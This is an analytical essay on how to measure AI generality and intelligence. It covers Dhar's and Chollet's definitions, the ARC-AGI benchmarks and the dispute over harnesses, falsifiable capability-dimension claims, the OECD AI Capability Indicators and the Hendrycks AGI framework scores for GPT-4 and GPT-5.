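### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind current tests and keep only the generality assumption, that a system should handle many tasks. The two they drop are stability, the assumption that a fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and realism, the assumption that a single underlying property, intelligence, explains success.

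Their basic measure of a model *M* is its expected score, *E*(*f*(*t*)), where *f*(*t*) is the model's score from 0 to 1 on a task *t* drawn at random from a distribution *Q*. This resembles Legg and Hutter's formula, except that the evaluator chooses *Q* instead of deriving the tasks' weights from their complexity.

They illustrate the argument with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises for all three games and succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the games' demands are incompatible. The example stipulates these outcomes, so it is a weak argument. The successful engineer also has a fixed list of tasks, but that list happens to be complete, and nobody who tests AI has a complete list.

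The empirical argument is that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles described below, are only weakly related to their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. If so, ARC-AGI scores are a poor way to predict which chatbot people will like. They are weaker evidence against the view that intelligence is real, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

Dhar and colleagues note that, of two models with the same average score, one may fail on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore propose plotting a model's success rate against difficulty, and define generality as 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of its successes along the difficulty scale.

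As printed, this formula can rate one system as less general than another even when it solves all the same tasks and many more. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. It would be better to measure how sharply success falls off near a system's limit. Both systems would then count as perfectly general, and testers would report the limit separately.

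The paper also proves that averaging over *n* independent tasks cuts the error of an estimate by a factor of about √*n*, so nine tasks would give a third of the error of one. But an earlier step in the derivation includes a separate error from the choice of tasks, which shrinks only when testers add tasks, not when they add questions to the same ones. This is a good reason to test many kinds of task, whatever one's view of intelligence.

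### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training examples, they can make a system perform well at almost any fixed set of tasks, even if it learns badly. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it knew beforehand. Leaving out some weights, his formula is:

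Intelligence = average over tasks of *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

*GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a task's solution that the training examples don't already provide. *P* is the share that the system had from the start, and *E* is the relevant information it received while learning. Chollet defines all three by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute this formula exactly either.

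An invented example shows how the measure allows for prior knowledge. Suppose a task has a *GD* of 0.8. A system with *P* = 0.1 and *E* = 0.3 scores 0.8/0.4, or 2. A system with *P* = 0.7 and *E* = 0.1 scores 0.8/0.8, or 1. The second system needed a third of the experience, but it scores half as much because it began with most of the solution.

In a test by the software company Agno, prior knowledge raised a model's score without making the model better at learning. Google's Gemini Flash scored 37.33 on public games from the latest version of ARC-AGI when it started without notes. When it started with notes that GPT-5.6 had made on the games, it scored 96.42 and produced a third as much output. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells, but the direction of the effect is hardly surprising.

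### A pair that the two meanings rank in opposite order

Imagine two systems, Archive and Novice, and a list of 1,000 tasks.

| | Archive | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do now | 900 | 50 |
| Examples it needs for each further task | 50,000 | 20 |
| Tasks it can do after 20 examples of each | 900 | 1,000 |
| Examples it needs to complete the list | 5 million | 19,000 |

Archive is 18 times as broad, but Novice learns far more efficiently, provided that its developers didn't secretly build in most of the other 950 tasks. Archive would rank first on a test that allows no learning, but Novice would rank first if the test allowed 20 examples of each task. Archive is the better choice for someone who needs 800 of these tasks done this afternoon, while Novice is better for someone whose tasks change every week.

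Legg and Hutter's measure of breadth also partly measures how efficiently an agent learns. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, and any reward it misses while finding out lowers its score.

### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI is the main attempt to test the second meaning. Chollet published the first version alongside his definition in 2019. To keep test-takers' prior knowledge roughly equal, he designed the tasks to rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of an object, a small number or a simple shape, which nearly everyone acquires in early childhood.

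An ARC-AGI-1 task works like the ConceptARC puzzles in the previous section. It has two to six worked examples, and the grids measure up to 30 by 30 squares, each in one of ten colours, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). In one kind of task, each example's first grid contains several shapes and its second contains only the largest. The usual scoring allows two attempts, but a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues allowed three and found that people averaged about 64% on the public evaluation set.

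ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. For example, a key at the edge of the grid may pair each colour with a number of holes, and the solver must count the holes in each of the other shapes and recolour it to match. Each task was solved by at least two people in the human trials, but the average participant solved only about 60% of them. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people can solve each task, and few individuals would get a perfect score.

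Models took about five years to do well on the first version. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing. Ordinary LLMs scored about 0% on the second version when it launched. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

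A system doesn't have to be general to score high on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant trained a model from scratch on ARC data with only 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation set, more than the average person in the 2024 study, and training and testing took a little over four hours in total on one GPU. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. The model's design reflects the structure of the puzzles, and its training data included altered copies of the examples, so the 76% largely reflects skill that comes from built-in knowledge and extra data, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

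### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game called cd82, in which one control rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to notice that a picture in the top left corner is the target, then turn and dip the bucket to reproduce it. Claude Opus 4.7 found both controls by its sixth step but never connected them to the picture, and scored zero.

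The score measures how much a player has to do before it succeeds. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each completed level is:

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize planned to stop runs at five times the human count, so 4% would be about the lowest score for completing a level. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The score therefore measures *E* in Chollet's formula, not computing cost.

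Accounts of the human baseline differ. The Decoder describes it as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median among the players who completed each level, from tests of about 500 members of the public. If, for example, the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player 16, a model that takes 16 scores 39% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. The median also excludes everyone who gave up, so it doesn't represent a typical player.

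A model can complete a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while working on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake, but the next one required the player to push shapes into matching spaces. The model kept using a version of its false theory and never recovered. ARC Prize could identify the mistake because it had the model's reasoning as well as its moves.

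### Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over harnesses

The table lists scores in the order the models appeared. The last column covers runs that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's figure) |
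| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The dispute began with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness, where it lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a run with two of the company's ordinary settings switched on. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises old material when a conversation gets too long. With both on, the model scored 38.3%, above Opus 5's 30.2%. But 38.3% is nearly five times the official score, and the title mentions only a tripling, so the two GPT-5.6 Sol scores may not cover the same games.

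Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He conceded that different settings for different companies make comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

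This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a harness can contain the knowledge that the model is supposed to acquire, which in Chollet's terms raises *P*. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness that people had designed for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness deliberately built with human knowledge, which scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when no model's official score had reached 1%.

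When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's scores and costs at four levels of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

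| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but this hardly matters, since the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Strangely, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as it did with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private puts more of its reasoning into its notes, which it keeps.

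TNW's headline goes too far, however. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so Astra still had to learn them. GPT-5.6 Sol also used retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%, so those features alone don't produce 99.9%. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% misled people because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage made that comparison.

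Astra's 62.7% is the score to use for comparing it with other companies' models in the same minimal setup. It is also the score to use for a trend, since the best standard score rose from 0.37% to 62.7% within six months. Astra scored 99.9% when it kept its train of thought, as OpenAI designed it to. This seems the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because the human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

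On that comparison, Astra at maximum effort in the adapter used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. People were still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity equivalent of a brain's work on one game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

### Practice before the first move

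ARC-AGI-3 starts counting experience when a game begins, so it doesn't count earlier practice on similar games. The designers tried to deal with this by making the games unfamiliar, but their general format has been public since the launch. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after then and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it trained on the test's own games.

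Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private test made up of interactive puzzle games, provides some indirect evidence. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of two rivals. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, but acknowledges that Witness results can't show what data Anthropic trained on.

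A model that can state the rules before its first move has a large *P*, so Chollet's formula would give it less credit for a quick win, but the benchmark's score does not adjust for *P*. The same doubt may apply to Astra, which also came out after the format was public. Testers could compare the model's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 with its efficiency on a kind of game that no developer has seen. If it needed many more actions than people do on the new game, prior practice would be the likely explanation for its earlier success.

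### Whether a new version moves the goalposts

ARC-AGI-3 is nearly solved, and ARC Prize is considering what the next generation should test. Replacing a solved test is unfair if its makers had said that passing it would prove a system had AGI, but ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Scores on the earlier versions also keep their meaning, since ARC Prize still publishes them.

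Before the launch, ARC Prize also predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, even in games that an AI could complete. Astra's results contradicted this, as ARC Prize acknowledged. The expectation behind each new version, that models would still fail at tasks people find manageable, has held up better. The newsletter writer Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on the first two versions but only 7.8% on the third. In Lakatos's terms, the move to games was therefore progressive.

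The low scores at each launch partly reflect how the designers chose the tasks, since they were looking for ones that people can do and models can't. A score below 1% shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are. Tasks that stay difficult also seem to be getting harder to find. A model came close to solving the first version after about five years, the second after less than a year and a half, and the third after about six months.

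The stated goal of the series is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No score on one benchmark could establish that a system has this ability. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Someone learning to run a shop or calm a frightened child has none of these advantages. Astra's results support the narrower claim that, if it keeps its reasoning, it can learn new games of this sort in about as few moves as successful human players.

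The claim that a gap remains has the opposite weakness. It is true if people acquire any skill more efficiently than AI does, so solving one version of the benchmark can't refute it. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize could make this testable by limiting the search. For instance, it could agree to say the gap has closed if a year's work on a stated budget produces no set of tasks that most untrained people solve and the best model mostly fails.

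ARC Prize says it is now exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly. These may be the most important things to measure next, but most people can't do them either. A model could fail such a test and still learn as efficiently as an ordinary person, so failing would not be evidence of the gap between people and AI that the first three versions of ARC-AGI were built to find.

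## The case for splitting a claim into capability dimensions

Learning an unfamiliar game is only part of what people mean by reasoning and generality. Someone who claims that a new model reasons better may have proofs in mind, or plans, or spotting patterns, and the model may have improved at one of these and not the others. One response is to replace the broad claim with narrower ones, each about a single ability, which researchers often call a capability dimension. The argument for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

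1. A broad claim about reasoning or generality covers several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.
2. Testers can give each ability its own tasks and its own threshold.
3. If a system misses one threshold, the result refutes an identifiable part of the claim.
4. The split claim is therefore more testable than the broad one.

In the first section's example, models improve at programming but not at reading maps. If the claim was that they would improve at both by a stated amount, it is clear that the part about reading maps is false. But there are objections to each premise of the argument and to the step from the premises to the conclusion.

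### Lists made for people

Most lists of abilities come from the study of people, and they may divide up a machine's abilities badly. A person who can follow an explanation usually remembers some of it the next day, so there is little reason to list the two abilities separately for people. An LLM can follow an explanation and keep none of it once the session ends, unless the harness stores it.

Jo and Wilson (2026) raise a related statistical problem in *Position*. The usual theories of human testing treat mistakes as random noise unrelated to the test-taker's ability. An LLM's mistakes often follow a pattern, because its accuracy shifts with the wording, the settings and whatever else is in its context. Suppose every deduction question has the same style, and Model B happens to do well on it. A thousand more such questions would make B's score more precise but leave its unfair advantage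 in place. To remove that advantage, testers would have to word each question in several ways.

Some measurements designed for people also lose their meaning when applied to AI systems. A long pause is a sign of effort or deliberation in a person, but a chatbot may pause only because its servers are busy. Jo and Wilson suggest that the amount of computation a reasoning model allocates to a problem may be a better counterpart to human response time.

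There is still a good case for assessing AI against a list of human abilities, as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) does. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) argues that human abilities provide a stable standard because they change little while AI changes quickly. Such a list also suits claims about human work, since whether a system could replace a receptionist depends on what the job requires, however the system works internally.

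A claim about deduction can still be refuted even if deduction turns out not to be a natural category of ability in machines, because we can check whether the model reaches the threshold on the stated tasks. A bad list of dimensions causes errors when someone uses a score to predict results on other tasks, and those predictions need their own evidence.

### Tasks that need several abilities

Jo and Wilson point out that a question in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning. If a model gets the question wrong, the answer alone doesn't show which ability was missing.

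Educational researchers do this with cognitive diagnostic models, which list the skills that each question needs. For example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. A test-taker who has the necessary skills may still slip and answer wrongly, with probability *s*, and one who lacks them may still guess correctly, with probability *g*. The tester also has to decide whether a question needs every skill listed for it (an "and" rule) or just one of them (an "or" rule). An "or" rule suits a geometry problem that can be solved with either algebra or a careful drawing.

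The choice of rule changes what a wrong answer means. A model that has one of two listed skills, with *s* = 5% and *g* = 10%, should get 10% of the questions right under the "and" rule and 95% under the "or" rule. A run of failures is therefore evidence that the model lacks at least one of the skills if the "and" rule applies, and that it lacks both if the "or" rule applies.

Testers can often find the missing skill by adding simpler questions. If a model can do 3 + 4 but fails at both 7 − 1 and 3 + 4 − 1, it probably can't subtract. If it fails only the long one, the problem is combining addition and subtraction. This is harder with deduction, because a deduction problem posed in words also tests reading. A tester could ask two questions about the same passage, one that requires a deduction and one whose answer is stated in the passage. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a more systematic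 check, which rates each benchmark question on 18 dimensions to find out whether the benchmark requires the abilities its designers meant to measure.

### Systems that pass every part

A system may reach the threshold for every ability and still fail at work that needs them all together. Someone organising a conference has to remember last week's decisions, learn the venue's rules, plan the timetable and notice when they are unsure. Suppose a model succeeds at each of these 90% of the time when tested separately. If its failures are independent, it should get all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it organises only 30% of conferences successfully, the separate scores don't measure something important to the task.

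Because of this objection, passing the separate parts isn't enough to infer the broad claim, though a test can still refute any single part. A test meant to support the broad claim should also include some combined tasks, with their own threshold. The 66% figure would be a reasonable starting threshold, because it is the result expected from the separate scores.

### Changing the list afterwards

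If a model fails on one ability, someone defending the claim can say that the ability was never very important. When Model B beats Model A on one ability and loses on another, some weightings of the two abilities put B ahead and others put A ahead. Splitting the claim might make this problem worse by giving the defender more results to choose from.

The scoring method is a similar choice. Many exams use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability from which questions a person got right as well as how many. Jo and Wilson note that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates under this method, because some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others. A defender who saw the results of both this method and a simple average before picking one would have another way to choose which model wins.

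Setting the list, weights, thresholds and scoring method in advance almost completely answers this objection but helps less with the others. It stops people from deciding afterwards which ability a mixed task was measuring, but somebody still has to design the simpler questions. It addresses the conference problem only if the list includes combined tasks, and it doesn't correct a list that suits people but not machines.

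### A worked set of falsification criteria

Suppose a company claims that "Model B reasons better and is more general than Model A" and has to say what it means. It lists deduction, induction (finding a rule from examples) and planning under "reasons better", and learning within a task and retention across sessions under "more general". It adds a separate claim about calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its success rate).

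The company also follows the template in the first section by naming the exact versions and settings, allowing one attempt per question, and setting a date. Both models get the same newly written tasks, with the wording varied, and run with their products' memory features switched on. The models, tasks and thresholds in the table are invented for illustration.

| Ability | Task | Comparison of B with A | Threshold for B | Refuting result |
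|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 1,000 eight-step logic problems that use made-up words | Share solved | Leads by at least 10 points | Leads by 5 points or less, or trails |
| Induction on new rules | 1,000 hidden rules for altering strings of letters, with four examples of each and a new string to alter | Share altered correctly | Leads by at least 10 points | Leads by 5 points or less, or trails |
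| Planning | 1,000 delivery schedules with deadlines, which a program checks | Share of valid plans | Leads by at least 10 points | Leads by 5 points or less, or trails |
| Learning within a task | 2,000 invented codes, with a test before and after 20 rounds of feedback | Rise in the share decoded | Rises by at least 10 points more | Rises by 5 points more or less than that |
| Retention across sessions | 1,000 accounts, each taught one invented procedure and tested in a new session a week later | Share that still follow it | At least equals A | Trails by 5 points or more |
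| Calibration | The first 1,000 answers that each model rates 90% likely to be right | Distance between 90% and the share that are right | At least 10 points closer | Closer by 5 points or less, or further away |

The gap between the threshold and the refuting result allows for chance variation in the scores. With 1,000 tasks, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of at most √(2 × 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 points. If B's true lead were exactly 10 points, the measured lead would be 5 points or less in only about 1.3% of tests. Testing learning requires 2,000 codes for the same precision, because each model's result is a difference between two scores.

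This margin matters more when there are several claims. If each of six true claims had a 5% chance of failing by bad luck, at least one would fail about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Lowering each claim's chance to 1.3% reduces that to at most about 8%.

Now suppose the tests produce these invented scores.

| Ability | Model A | Model B | B's advantage in points | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
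| Deduction | 71% | 88% | 17 | Stands |
| Induction on new rules | 52% | 66% | 14 | Stands |
| Planning | 48% | 55% | 7 | Undecided |
| Learning within a task | Up 31 points, from 20% to 51% | Up 33 points, from 60% to 93% | 2 | Refuted |
| Retention across sessions | 64% | 41% | −23 | Refuted |
| Calibration | 22 points off | 8 points off | 14 | Stands |

B reasons better in two of the three ways the company listed. Planning needs a larger test, and 4,000 schedules would probably settle it, because the standard deviation would fall to about 1.1 points. The claim that B is more general failed on both measures. But none of the six rows shows how many kinds of work each model can do, so a company that meant breadth by "more general" would have needed another row.

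With equal weights, B leads by about 5 points on average. Giving retention three times the weight of the other abilities puts A ahead by about 2. Averaging such different quantities is dubious, and if the company had waited for the results before choosing weights, it could have made either average look natural.

The retention result could still have a cause other than a lack of ability, such as a fault in B's memory feature on the day of the test. The Duhem problem applies to narrow claims as much as to broad ones, but a narrow claim leaves fewer possible causes to check, and checking them doesn't require reconsidering the deduction score.

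The company also objects that comparing learning by points gained ignores how much room each model had to improve. B started at 60% and gained 33 of a possible 40 points, while A gained 31 of a possible 80. Measured by the share of initial failures overcome, B scored about 83% and A about 39%. Carro and colleagues warn that people who confuse a metric with what it is meant to measure can no longer judge whether the metric is appropriate.

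The company's complaint is reasonable, and the metric was probably a poor choice. The published claim is still false, because it was about the rise in points. The company can publish a new claim with the better metric and test both models on new codes. It can't rescore the old codes instead, because it already knows that the new metric favours B on them.

### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators split AI's abilities into nine scales and describe five levels on each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving information in a web search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

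According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts placed AI on each scale using formal tests where good ones existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. They used their own judgement where this evidence was lacking, especially at the higher levels and in areas such as creativity and social interaction, which have few formal tests.

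The table gives the ratings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Scale | Level | Systems or abilities behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o, which only just reach the level |
| Social interaction | 2 | LLMs with good social memory; social robots with basic perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to narrow work such as logistics |
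| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | LLMs that monitor their own understanding but struggle with unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs that generalise from stored knowledge but don't learn in real time |
| Vision | 3 | Systems that cope with modest changes in lighting and shape |
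| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in highly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

These ratings fit the premise that a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025), a post by the team behind the indicators, puts LLMs at level 3 for language but only level 1 for problem solving, where much older symbolic programs reached level 2. But the evidence is rather weak, because the experts had already decided to judge the abilities separately.

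### Whether a placement could be wrong

A capability level described in words is easier to understand than a benchmark score, but it can be harder to refute. The OECD's short description of level 3 for language includes "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". The OECD rates LLMs at level 3 because they have most of the other aspects of the level, even though it reports that they can't do well-formed analytical reasoning, make up information and don't learn dynamically.

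The report's two chapters also give different rules for assigning a level. In the overview, a system has to show "most aspects" of a level consistently and reliably. In the OECD's chapter on method, a rating means that AI can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. Under the "all" rule, the failure at analytical reasoning would refute the language rating, and LLMs would drop to level 2. Under the "most" rule, a critic would need a numbered list of the aspects and a success rate that qualifies as reliable.

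The creativity rating has the same problem. Level 3 includes integrating ideas across domains, and it isn't obvious that AlphaZero, a program for playing board games, does this. But showing that AlphaZero lacks this aspect wouldn't refute the rating if it has most of the others.

Levels also don't mean the same thing on every scale, so a 3 on two scales doesn't show that AI is equally advanced in both areas. The OECD acknowledges that the experts expected AI to overcome hallucination, its tendency to make things up, at different levels on different scales. Critical evaluation of knowledge belongs to level 3 for metacognition, while critical thinking belongs to level 5 for language. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

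Every rating was 2 or 3, partly because the scales' designers put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what was still hard for it at levels 4 and 5. The OECD team's summary that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales" may nonetheless be true.

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine of its scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But each rating describes the best system in its own area, so the nine 5s might belong to nine specialised systems. To support a claim that AGI exists, a single system would have to reach level 5 on every scale and use the abilities together.

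These faults are not hard to fix in principle. For each level, the OECD could list the aspects, state how many a system needs, and set a test and a pass rate for each aspect. It already accepts evidence from outside researchers through an online repository and plans to start developing tests in 2027 for poorly covered levels. Until those tests exist, a critic who disagrees with a placement mostly has to persuade the experts.

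The ratings are also old, predating OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which the team left for the next edition. *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on the European Commission's online forum Futurium, still called the indicators a beta version and made keeping them up to date a priority for 2026. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, but in June 2026 its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no revised ratings.

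*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) presents a new use for the indicators. It compares AI's abilities with those that each occupation requires, and treats a smaller gap as a sign of greater exposure to AI. If the measure relies on the ratings from November 2024, it will overstate the gap wherever AI has improved since then. A newer model's success can show that those ratings are out of date, but not that they were wrong, because they describe the systems of 2024.

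## Two cognitive frameworks and the scores they give

The OECD rates the best system in each area, while two other frameworks score a single system on each of ten abilities and report the scores separately as its cognitive profile. The framework that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025 has produced scores for two real models. Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 has stricter rules for testing, but its published profiles describe imaginary systems.

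### The definition and the theory behind it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth of its abilities and its level of skill. This is the psychometric definition that Gary Marcus helped write and that Forrester accused him of abandoning. The definition's ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning at the bottom.

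Psychologists derived these layers using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. Suppose many people take four tests, and their scores correlate as follows (the figures are invented).

| | History facts | Picture patterns | Letter series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
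| History facts | – | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Picture patterns | – | – | 0.64 |

A single factor isn't enough to explain these correlations, even though all of them are positive. If it were, the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its own correlation with the factor. The vocabulary–history correlation times the pictures–letters correlation would then equal the vocabulary–pictures correlation times the history–letters correlation, because both products contain the same four loadings. But the first product is about 0.41 and the second is about 0.10.

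Two factors, knowledge and reasoning, fit exactly if each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.5. Tests of the same factor then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests of different factors at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. General intelligence, the top level of the theory, is supposed to explain why the broad factors correlate with each other.

Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of real test scores this way for his 1993 survey. Hendrycks and colleagues say that almost all the major intelligence tests clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory's design, explicitly or implicitly. They call the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also direct readers to its critics.

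Factor analysis finds patterns in how people differ, and machines may not differ in the same ways. It also can't determine how much each ability should contribute to a definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability 10% to favour breadth, and concede that other weights could be reasonable.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

A score of 100% signifies AGI. The table gives the points out of ten for each ability.

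| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in the short term | 2 | 4 |
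| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten points of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both because it could not process images or sound, so those points reflect new kinds of input and output more than better thinking. Another 13 points came from reasoning and mathematics.

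Both models got the same total for retrieval, with 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations. For speed, both got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic, but nothing for seven other tasks, such as reacting to a signal or drawing circles with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues note that several of these tasks involve images or sound, which GPT-5 handles slowly.

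The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition gives scores for only these two models, so neither total is an estimate for Astra or any other 2026 model.

### On-the-spot reasoning

This ability covers problems that a test-taker can't solve by relying only on learned habits. It has five subtests.

| Subtest | Example | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
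| Deduction | Work out who comes from Shanghai and has a master's degree from facts about who knows whom | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | Find the rule behind a pattern and supply the missing part | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | Fit three cities into a 14-day trip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | Sort cards by an unstated rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |

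In the planning example, a traveller must spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The solution is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London on day 7 and fly to Bucharest on day 10. The stays add up to 16 days, but the trip takes 14 because each flight day counts towards both cities.

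GPT-4's zero for deduction is surprising, since it drew logical conclusions almost perfectly in Wu and colleagues' tests when the premises fitted common sense. Both results can be right if the deduction problems differed in difficulty. A zero means GPT-4 didn't do well enough to earn a point, but it may still have solved some problems. The rise from 0 to 7 therefore doesn't show that AI systems first became able to reason between 2023 and 2025.

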